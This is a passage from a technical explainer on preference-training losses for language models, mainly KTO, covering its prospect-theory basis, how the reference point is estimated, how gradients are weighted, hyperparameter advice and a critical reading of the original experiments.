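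Online IPO is the case $\lambda=1$, where both responses always come from the current policy. This fixes two weaknesses of a static dataset. The responses are now independent draws from the same distribution, as IPO's derivation requires, and the labels cover what the policy actually writes. It also changes the solution. A response's value is now its win rate against the policy itself, so if training settles, it settles on a policy that satisfies

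$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g_\pi(y)/\beta}$$

where $g_\pi(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against responses from $\pi$. Given the KL penalty, no other policy does better against this one, which makes it an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. IPO-MD, a 2024 variant, mixes the current policy with an older one when drawing responses, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ below 1 and makes oscillation less likely.

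In a run with several rounds, developers should measure both KL divergence and win rate against the original model. If they replace the reference model each round, the logged KL divergence restarts from zero and leaves out the drift from earlier rounds. If preferences are cyclic, each new policy can beat the last one without any overall improvement.

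## Training on single good or bad labels: KTO

All the losses so far compare two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes one response at a time, labelled good or bad. Without a second response for comparison, the loss needs another standard for judging whether the policy has made a response likely enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues took that standard and the shape of the loss from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles.

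### The value curve in prospect theory

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100. Its average payoff is $60, but most people would accept a sure payment of far less than that instead.

Prospect theory accounts for this partly with a curve that turns outcomes into subjective values. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, make three assumptions about it. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, instead of looking at the total wealth they end up with. A change matters less the further it lies from the reference point, a property known as diminishing sensitivity. And losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. For an outcome $z$ and a reference point $z_0$, the usual formula is

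$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how fast sensitivity diminishes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of loss aversion. The median person in the original experiments had $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$.

With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of 58 and losing $100 has a value of −129. The gamble's average value is about 20, the same as a certain gain of $30. Under this curve, people also take risks to avoid losses. A certain loss of $50 has a value of −70, while a coin flip between losing $100 and losing nothing averages −65, so the coin flip seems better. The curve is concave above the reference point and convex below it.

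Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, the tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Under a typical weighting curve, the 80 per cent chance of winning counts as about 0.6 and the 20 per cent chance of losing as about 0.26. The gamble is then worth only a few dollars, so in this example the weighting matters about as much as the value curve.

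### From dollars to log-ratios

To apply the theory to a language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the amount of money with a response's log-ratio, $r(x,y)$. The outcome and the reference point are therefore both log-ratios, measured in nats. They keep the value curve, with some changes, and drop probability weighting.

The main change is to the curve's shape. The KTO paper reports that the original curve's exponent makes training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function $\sigma$ instead. One reason for the instability is that the original curve's slope is proportional to the distance from the reference point raised to the power −0.12, so it is infinite at the reference point, where every response starts. Like the original curve, $\sigma$ is concave above its midpoint and convex below, but it levels off at 0 and 1, while the original keeps growing.

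The parameter $\beta$ sets the scale of the new curve, and a higher $\beta$ makes the value level off after fewer nats. Unlike DPO's $\beta$, this one doesn't come from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, but Ethayarajh and colleagues say the two have a similar effect in practice. They also replace the loss aversion coefficient $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for responses labeled good ("desirable") and $\lambda_U$ for responses labeled bad ("undesirable").

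### Human-aware losses

KTO is one member of a larger family that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses, or HALOs. For a loss to belong, one must be able to write it, apart from a constant, as an average of terms of the form

$$\pm\,v\Big(c\,r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[c\,r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a positive scaling factor and $Q$ is a distribution over responses to the same prompt. The reference point is the average scaled log-ratio over responses drawn from $Q$. The function $v$ must never decrease, and it must be concave for positive inputs.

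DPO belongs to this family. If $c=\beta$, $v=\log\sigma$, and $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected response $y_l$, the term becomes $\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the margin, and negating it gives the DPO loss. The rejected response is then the reference point, and the preferred response is a gain if its log-ratio is higher. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the clipped loss used in PPO also belongs to the family.

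However, the definition does not require losses to weigh more than gains, or sensitivity to diminish below the reference point. DPO qualifies even though its $\log\sigma$ is concave everywhere, which means a pair in the wrong order keeps a strong gradient however far apart the log-ratios are. Even a straight line would qualify as $v$. But the same construction fails for IPO, because IPO's squared error rises again once the margin passes its target. Whether a loss is human-aware therefore has little to do with how well it limits drift.

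### The KTO loss

The loss for a dataset of single responses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The first line averages over the data. The term $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero. The second line gives a good response more value as its log-ratio rises above $z_0$. The third line gives a bad response more value as its log-ratio falls below $z_0$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default.

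The invented responses from the first section have log-ratios of +3 and −2. In this example, the first has a good label and the second a bad one, and they no longer need to share a prompt. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference point of 1 nat, the good response has a value of $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ and a loss of 0.45. The bad one has a value of $\sigma(0.3)=0.57$ and a loss of 0.43. At the start of training, all log-ratios and the reference point are zero, so every response has a loss of 0.5 whatever the value of $\beta$.

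With both weights at 1, the loss on a good response is $\sigma(-\beta(r-z_0))$. This is the sigmoid loss for pairs, with a shared reference point in place of the rejected response's log-ratio. Like the pair loss, it tolerates random label errors but has the drawback that no finite log-ratio minimizes the expected loss, even for a response that only 60 per cent of users like.

### Estimating the reference point

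Since no rejected response is available to serve as the reference point, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. The reference point is then the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which is the KL divergence:

$$z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Computing this would mean generating responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses already in the batch. It gives each prompt $x_i$ a response $y_j$ that belongs to a different prompt, computes the log-ratio of each mismatched pair, averages them over the $m$ pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

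$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i\ne j}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Every example in the batch uses the same reference point. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +2, −1, +4 and −3, the reference point is their average, 0.5 nats. If the log-ratios are +1, −6, −2 and −1, the average is −2, which KTO replaces with zero.

This estimate can be far from the KL divergence. The KL divergence is an average over responses the policy writes, but these responses come from the dataset and are paired with the wrong prompts. Neither model would answer a tax question with a recipe, and the log-ratio for such a pair mostly reflects changes that apply to any prompt, such as a new tone or a different typical length. If the policy learns something specific to tax questions, the estimate may barely change. The estimate is also shared across prompts, though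 the KL divergence will usually be larger for a prompt that calls for a long essay than for one that calls for a single word.

Replacing negative averages with zero biases the estimate upward in small batches. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 nats. The estimate will then average about 2 nats in batches of four and about 0.5 nats in batches of 64.

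Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but consider the bias desirable. They cite the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily, and argue that a rater would overweight recently judged responses, whether or not those responses suit the prompt. The analogy is loose, because a training batch is drawn at random from the whole dataset, not from what a particular rater has just seen.

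Small errors in the reference point hardly matter at $\beta=0.1$, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. Moving the reference point by 5 nats changes the gradient from a response near the midpoint by only 6 per cent. This fits with an ablation in the KTO paper, in which fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by about four points on two reasoning benchmarks. An error of 40 nats would reduce the gradient by over 90 per cent.

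An earlier draft of the KTO paper defined the loss using the estimate from mismatched prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues later put the KL divergence itself in the definition and presented the estimate as a practical approximation. They also moved the class weights and $\beta$ into the value function, to make it easier to compare with Tversky and Kahneman's formula. The newer presentation is clearer but matches the code less closely, because its loss contains a quantity that training never computes.

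### Why no gradient passes through it

KTO's reference point $z_0$ depends on the policy, but each training step treats it as a fixed number and does not differentiate the loss through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this more stable. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to diffusion language models, also treats the reference point as fixed.

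Ethayarajh and colleagues use the KL term to explain why KTO works. If the policy raises the log-ratio of a good response by making all sorts of text more likely, they argue, the KL divergence rises too and the policy makes no progress. They conclude that the policy must learn what specifically makes the response good.

This is true of the value of the loss, but not of the update. If no gradient passes through $z_0$, the update has no term that keeps it low. And if the log-ratio and the reference point rise together, their difference stays the same, so the weight on the response's gradient does too. A moving reference point can therefore prolong a blunt rise instead of stopping it. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, the gradient of a good response with a log-ratio of 40 nats gets 14 times as much weight when the reference point is also 40 as when it is zero.

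The bad responses in the data do more to stop it. If a good and a bad response have the same log-ratio and equal weights, their pulls are equal and opposite. When a change makes good and bad responses more likely to the same degree, their pulls on that change cancel, leaving only what distinguishes good responses from bad ones. This requires the two classes to have similar total weight.

### How hard each response pulls

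The gradient of the loss on a good response is

$$-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad z=r(x,y)-z_0$$

A training step on a good response therefore raises its log-probability, with a weight that depends on the response's distance from the reference point. For a bad response, the step lowers the log-probability, and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The next table compares the weight for a good response at $\beta=0.1$ with its weight under $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, the logistic loss that DPO uses for pairs.

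| Log-ratio minus reference point (nats) | KTO weight | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|
| −80 | 0.00003 | 0.100 |
| −20 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| −2 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| +20 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| +80 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

The logistic loss and KTO both give little weight to good responses that are already well above the reference point. But the logistic loss gives the most weight to good responses that have become much less likely, while KTO gives these almost none. At 80 nats below the reference point, the logistic weight is about 3,000 times KTO's.

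KTO has the same trade-off as the sigmoid loss for pairs. It avoids fitting wrong labels, which Ethayarajh and colleagues see as a possible advantage, but they admit that it may also underfit correct responses that are hard to learn.

Whether an example is "hard" here depends on how much the response's probability has changed since the start of training, so a correct answer to which the reference model assigns an extremely low probability still begins with the full weight of 0.025. The examples most at risk are those that conflict with the rest of the data. These include wrong labels, but also exceptions, such as a prompt that should be refused in a dataset that mostly rewards compliance.

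Correctly labelled responses can lose a lot of probability during training, as they did in Razin and colleagues' experiment with unsafe prompts. At 50 nats below the reference point, KTO's weight is less than 3 per cent of its maximum, so if good responses fell that far in a KTO run, further training would do little to raise them again.

KTO also gives almost no weight to a bad response that the policy has made far more likely than the reference point, though producing such responses may be the habit a developer wants to remove.

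KTO gives every response full weight at first, whether its label is right or wrong. It discounts a mislabelled example only if the network learns the general pattern from correctly labelled examples before it memorises the mislabelled one. If the network memorises the mislabelled example first, the response moves above the reference point, and its weight falls because the policy has already learned the error.

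Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs when underfitting is a concern. At $\beta=0.01$, a good response 80 nats below the reference point keeps 86 per cent of the maximum weight, compared with 0.13 per cent at $\beta=0.1$. A mislabelled response at the same distance keeps the same weight, so lowering $\beta$ also removes most of the protection against labelling errors.

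### When labels contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a theorem about disagreement. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers response A to response B, with $p$ above one half. To use these comparisons in KTO, split each one into a good label for the preferred response and a bad label for the other. With both weights at 1, the average total loss on the two responses is

$$1-(2p-1)\Big[\sigma\big(\beta(r_A-z_0)\big)-\sigma\big(\beta(r_B-z_0)\big)\Big]$$

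If $z_0$ is fixed, this is lowest when the log-ratio of A is as high as possible and that of B as low as possible, so the best policy always answers A. DPO's best policy, by contrast, depends on the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

If the reference model favours B strongly enough, DPO's best policy will still produce B more often, even though most raters prefer A. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes.

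This is less alarming because it happens only when the reference model strongly favours the minority's response. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds in favour of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so B stays ahead only if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1. If the reference model favoured B by 1,000 to 1, the DPO policy would favour it by about 17 to 1. This is arguably the intended behaviour, since a 60 per cent majority is modest evidence and the purpose of the KL penalty is to stop modest evidence from overturning a strong prior. A developer who finds the policy too cautious can lower $\beta$, and at 0.05 the multiplier is about 3,300.

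The case for KTO is stronger when the reference model favours B for a bad reason, such as A being longer. Odds of 58 to 1 are a difference of only about 4 nats in log-probability, and a few extra tokens in A could alone create that difference.

KTO's best policy always gives the majority answer, A, whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent and whatever the value of $\beta$. By contrast, IPO multiplies the odds of A by only 2.7 when the majority is 60 per cent and $\beta=0.1$. IPO would do worse than DPO by the theorem's standard, but only because it does what its designers intended. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that it could make people's preferences more uniform if KTO-trained models were widely used.

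The theorem's proof also depends on holding the reference point fixed while the policy changes. If $z_0$ were really the KL divergence, it would change too. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy answers A, and let $h=r_A-r_B$. With only two possible responses, the KL divergence is $q\,r_A+(1-q)\,r_B$, so

$$r_A-z_0=(1-q)\,h,\qquad r_B-z_0=-q\,h$$

The gain from A is thus multiplied by the probability of not answering A, so it falls to zero as $q$ approaches 1. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the same damping factor for KTO applied to a yes-or-no classifier.

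Suppose that the reference model favours B by 30 nats and $\beta=0.1$. If the policy always answers A, the expression in square brackets is 0.5. If it divides its answers almost evenly between A and B, the expression is 0.64, which gives a lower loss. So in the situation the theorem was meant to address, the loss as defined is lowest for a policy that divides its answers almost evenly, however large the majority.

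Training would not stop there. Because no gradient passes through the reference point, each step still makes A more likely and B less likely, and the policy moves towards always answering A. The theorem therefore describes reasonably well where KTO training leads, but not the policy that minimises its loss.

Unequal weights change the picture again. On average, KTO raises a response's log-ratio if the share of its labels that are good exceeds

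$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

and lowers it otherwise. With equal weights, the threshold is 50 per cent. If $\lambda_D$ is 4/3 and $\lambda_U$ is 1, it falls to 43 per cent, so with a majority of less than 57 per cent KTO pushes both A and B up. Setting the weights amounts to deciding how much approval a response needs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about intransitive preferences, but it covers only disagreement over a single pair. In the first section's example of a true cycle, each response wins exactly half its comparisons, so its average KTO loss is 0.5 at any log-ratio. If other training had moved the policy away from the reference model, KTO would leave it where it was, while DPO would pull it back because the reference model is DPO's best policy here.

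### Likelihood and human value

Suppose a scoring function is changed by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, so that every response to an easy question gets, say, 2 extra points. As the first section explained, this changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that it changes how much value people get from the responses, because the value curve isn't a straight line. A loss that fits the preferences perfectly may therefore fail to maximise human value. They suggest this helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

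The mathematical claim is sound if the reference point stays fixed when the scores change, as it does in the proof. But in the definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average score. Adding 2 to every response's score also raises the reference point by 2, so the values stay the same.

Even with a fixed reference point, the theorem would not favour KTO. The two scoring functions have the same optimal policy and therefore the same log-ratios for it. KTO computes its loss from log-ratios alone, so the loss provides no way to determine which function describes the raters. If human judges do rate KTO's responses higher than GPT-4 does, the reason is probably something else, such as length or style.

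### How much of the psychology remains

By default, KTO keeps less of prospect theory than its name suggests.

| Part of the theory | For gambles with money | In KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dollars won or lost | Log-ratio of a response |
| Reference point | No change in wealth | Average log-ratio of mismatched prompts and responses, or zero if that is negative |
| Diminishing sensitivity | A loss 40 times as large has about two-thirds of the slope | From 2 to 80 nats, the slope falls by a factor of about 740 |
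| Loss aversion | Losses weigh 2.25 times as much | None, since both weights are 1 |
| Probability weighting | Small probabilities count for too much | None |

The row on diminishing sensitivity matters most because it explains why KTO discounts extreme examples. The discounting comes from the logistic function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues adopted for numerical reasons. Under Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a good response 80 nats below the reference point would still affect the gradient about two-thirds as strongly as one 2 nats below. If discounting such responses protects KTO from noisy labels, that protection comes from replacing Tversky and Kahneman's curve.

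Setting $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 doesn't restore loss aversion either, because prospect theory applies $\lambda$ to outcomes below the reference point, while KTO applies its weights to labels. A good response therefore has the weight $\lambda_D$ on both sides of the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point this out and suggest, as future work, giving good responses a higher weight while they are below the reference point.

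A rater who reads a chatbot's answer also can't see how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write it, whereas someone who wins $100 knows the amount. The same answer can have a log-ratio of +10 at one point in training and −10 at another, though its reader would value it equally both times. Tversky and Kahneman limited their 1992 theory to monetary outcomes for simplicity. Other researchers have since found support for it in other settings, but Liu and colleagues, who include KTO's first author, concede that it isn't guaranteed to extend to generated text.

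They nevertheless try to restore the part that KTO dropped. They argue that if people misjudge how likely a model is to produce various outputs, training should use outputs in proportion to those perceived probabilities. Their first version discards tokens at random to imitate the weighting curve. They prefer a simpler version that replaces the random choice with fixed limits, keeping the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model between 0.22 and 4.48, or 1.5 nats in either direction. They also update the reference model every few steps by copying in the policy from the previous step.

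Liu and colleagues applied both changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, and trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions. Online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training without the changes, but offline training matched it once they were added. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence for the psychological theory behind the changes. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, and without that step the models did no better than with ordinary offline training. The limits on the ratio represent human perception in the theory, but the researchers chose the range that worked best instead of deriving it from measurements of people.

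Updating the reference model frequently also reduces the effect of KTO's value curve. If the reference model is only a step or so behind the policy, log-ratios will usually stay near zero, where the logistic function is almost a straight line. The log-ratios also no longer measure distance from the original model, as in the multi-round training described earlier.

Another experiment used mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and human perception should be irrelevant. Sampling new responses only once every 64 steps made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but the modified version matched the 59 per cent accuracy of fully online training. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the model reasons in human language. A simpler explanation is that limiting the probability ratios makes training on older responses more stable, which is why PPO introduced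 clipping.

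## Setting up KTO and reading its original experiments

KTO can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly, with one row per response. Most public datasets contain pairs instead, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, labeling the preferred response good and the other bad. They call this a naive assumption. If both answers to an arithmetic question are wrong, one still gets a good label, and if both are excellent, one still gets a bad label.

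Ratings on a scale allow better labels. On a ten-point scale, for example, one can label responses above 5.5 good and those below it bad. Two responses rated 9 and 8 then both count as good, whereas a pair made from them would count against the 8. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving extreme ratings more weight. TRL's trainer has one weight for all good responses and one for all bad ones, so this requires changing its code.

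According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in TRL, the trainer splits pairs automatically. It reads the rows in their stored order because it builds the mismatched prompts and responses for the reference point from neighbouring rows, so it's worth shuffling the data first. A file sorted by label would produce batches whose responses are all good or all bad. If two responses to the same prompt are neighbours, a "mismatched" response may still answer its new prompt well. The trainer also cuts off everything after 1,024 tokens by default, including the prompt, so a long response can lose the ending that its label was based on.

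Old KTO scripts may need a small change because TRL moved KTO to its experimental module in version 1.0. PyPI's *TRL* page for version 1.11.0, from August 2026, lists KTO among the main trainers again.

### Learning rate, β and batch size

The paper and the library give different advice on several settings.

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face | TRL default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, but usually at most 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
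| β | 0.1 in most cases | No range given | 0.1 |
| Responses per step on each device | At least 2 | At least 4 | 8 |
| Responses per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 | 8 per device |
| Total weight of good responses, divided by that of bad ones | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 | Depends on the data, as both weights are 1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that KTO's best rate was usually two to ten times DPO's. They give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the usual DPO rate for a model with eight billion parameters and recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Their explanation is that log-ratios, measured from the reference point, tend to be smaller in KTO. This can't be the full explanation, because AdamW rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most constant differences in scale.

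Hugging Face's learning-rate limit of 10⁻⁶ at $\beta=0.1$ is a fifth of the paper's recommendation. For lower values of $\beta$, Hugging Face advises reducing the learning rate too, while the paper keeps 5 × 10⁻⁶ at $\beta=0.05$. Neither publishes the results behind its rule in enough detail to settle the disagreement. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* reports win rates of 64.8 per cent at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 64.7 per cent at 10⁻⁶ in one small test on a diffusion language model with $\beta=0.2$. A sensible plan is to start at 10⁻⁶, then try 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, comparing win rates instead of losses.

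Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ of 0.01 to 0.1 for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for a strong chat model. When a response is 10 nats from the reference point, it keeps 79 per cent of its initial weight in the gradient at $\beta=0.1$, but less than 3 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. A strong model has less to gain from each label, so it makes sense for this weight to fall sooner.

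The best choice still depends on the goal. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the paper recommends either supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO with $\beta=0.1$, or KTO alone with $\beta=0.5$. KTO alone scored higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chat responses (16.6 against 13.0), but much lower on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks (20.4 against 32.4).

Developers often process a few responses at a time and combine several steps into one update, so batch size depends on both the number of responses per step and the number of steps per update. KTO estimates the reference point separately in each step, so adding more steps doesn't improve the estimate. If memory is short, it's better to keep at least four responses per step and reduce the number of steps per update.

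### When the reference point can be zero

Estimating the reference point takes an extra forward pass on the mismatched responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues say one can skip it and set $z_0=0$ in the common case where the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses. The policy has then already learned what good responses look like, so KTO mostly takes probability away from bad responses and spreads it over many others, and the estimate soon approaches zero. They consider the estimate necessary if the fine-tuning used different data or if there was none.

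TRL offers this as `loss_type="apo_zero_unpaired"`, which uses KTO's formula with the reference point set to zero. Hugging Face recommends it when the good responses are better than what the model would normally write. A short trial run with ordinary KTO can help with the decision, since the trainer logs the reference point as `kl`. If `kl` stays near zero, removing the reference point would change little.

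### Weighting unequal numbers of good and bad responses

People rarely give equal numbers of good and bad labels. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the two weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones. With $\lambda_U=1$, the ratio is $\lambda_D/10$, so $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. Hugging Face's narrower range gives 10 to 13.3. If the counts were reversed, $\lambda_D$ would stay at 1 and $\lambda_U$ would be between 6.7 and 10.

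These weights also change the share of good labels a response needs before KTO tends to make it more likely. As the previous section showed, that threshold is $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. With weights of 10 and 1, it is one in eleven, which equals the share of good labels in the whole dataset. KTO then favours responses that do better than the dataset's average, even if most people dislike them. That is reasonable if the imbalance comes from how people gave feedback, such as users rarely clicking thumbs-up. It is less reasonable if the model's responses really are bad ten times out of eleven, because a response can then beat the average and still be bad.

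Small batches make the imbalance worse. With one good response in eleven, a random batch of eight has no good responses 47 per cent of the time, and the update then only pushes probabilities down. A batch of 32 has none about 5 per cent of the time. A large weight on good responses also increases the harm from labelling errors, since each response wrongly labelled good counts as much as ten or more labelled bad.

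The best ratio varied between datasets in the paper's tests. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed some of the labels from a mixture of three datasets, a ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever class was smaller. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Moderate changes in weight had large effects even on a balanced version of UltraFeedback. A KTO-trained model scored 52.6 on BBH with both weights at 1, 45.4 with $\lambda_D$ raised to 1.33, which is still within the recommended range, and 30.5 with $\lambda_D$ cut to 0.5. But both changes raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by one or two points.

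The recommendation favours good responses slightly because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic text, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1.

### Signs of a bad run

The trainer logs `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` as in DPO, but in KTO they cover good and bad responses, respectively. The paper's most useful warning sign is a fall in both, which usually means the learning rate is too high.

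| In the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Good and bad log-ratios both fall | The learning rate is too high |
| Good stays flat while bad falls | Often normal, especially if the reference model is already well trained |
| Good and bad both rise | The policy is learning what the two classes share, such as their format; the weight on bad responses may be too low |
| The reference point stays at zero | The mismatched log-ratios average zero or less; expected after fine-tuning on the same good responses |
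| The loss stays near its starting value | The policy isn't telling the classes apart; the learning rate may be too low or the labels uninformative |

As with paired losses, the margin between the log-ratios of good and bad responses can rise while both log-ratios fall, although Hugging Face describes a rising margin as a sign of improvement.

The starting loss should be half the average weight, which makes it a quick check on the weights. With the default weights of 1, it should be 0.5. For the dataset with 1,000 good responses weighted at 10 and 10,000 bad ones weighted at 1, it should be about 0.91.

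### The original case for KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO in 2024 on four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and on the first Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained the models on a mixture of three public preference datasets: Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, whose preferences come from Reddit votes. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the answers that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets.

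After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every model size, even though splitting the pairs removed the information about which responses belonged together. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO. DPO without fine-tuning produced much longer responses, some of which contained whole invented conversations. In 2024, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* accordingly stated that a good enough base model might not need fine-tuning before KTO.

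The results for small models are less informative than they look, because any two methods will perform about equally when neither helps much. In an earlier comparison on the same models, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning at sizes up to seven billion parameters.

That comparison also included a much cruder method, which gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on these fixed responses with PPO's clipped loss. Surprisingly, it matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it was harder to tune. So for most of these models, a good-or-bad signal was enough to match DPO even without KTO's value curve.

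The most striking result came when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a newer model, Zephyr's fine-tuned starting model with seven billion parameters, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and TydiQA contains questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
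| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is probably real, but a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. Every GSM8K score from these runs is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the researchers used 200 of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. With that many questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 5 points. On TydiQA, KTO lost about 5 points.

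The runs in the last column test whether KTO benefits from data that began as pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly kept only one response to each prompt, so no comparison was left. Trained on half as many responses, KTO still did much better than DPO on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.

They repeated the test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO beat the dataset's own answers 63.1 per cent of the time. The figure was 65.2 per cent for KTO with all the data and 60.0 per cent for DPO. These results show that KTO can work without pairs, but they do not show that it beats DPO, because each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points at 90 per cent confidence.

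In another test, they discarded up to 90 per cent of the good responses, kept all the bad ones, and set $\lambda_D=13.33$ to compensate. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete pairs. However, the remaining responses came from the same datasets, and real feedback may differ in more than the number of labels. For example, users might give mostly good ratings on one kind of question and mostly bad ratings on another.

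Human judges gave KTO a clearer lead than GPT-4 did. Annotators compared responses from the two Mistral models with OpenAssistant's answers on 214 prompts, skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge. They preferred KTO's response 72.9 per cent of the time and DPO's 62.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 preferred KTO's response 65.2 per cent of the time and DPO's 60.0 per cent, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 agreed with the human judgements only about two-thirds of the time. Nobody compared KTO's responses directly with DPO's, which would have been a more sensitive test.

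The main weakness of these experiments is tuning. Unless they say otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method with DPO's default learning rate and optimiser. They later advised a higher learning rate for KTO, so the comparison may understate how well KTO can do. But the default may not be the best rate for DPO on each of these models either, and a poorly tuned DPO would make KTO look better. The models are also old, and most of the labels came from converted pairs instead of people rating single responses. The experiments justify trying KTO on paired data, but they are weak evidence for preferring it to a carefully tuned DPO.

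### Which parts of the loss made a difference

The researchers also changed one part of KTO at a time in the Zephyr run.

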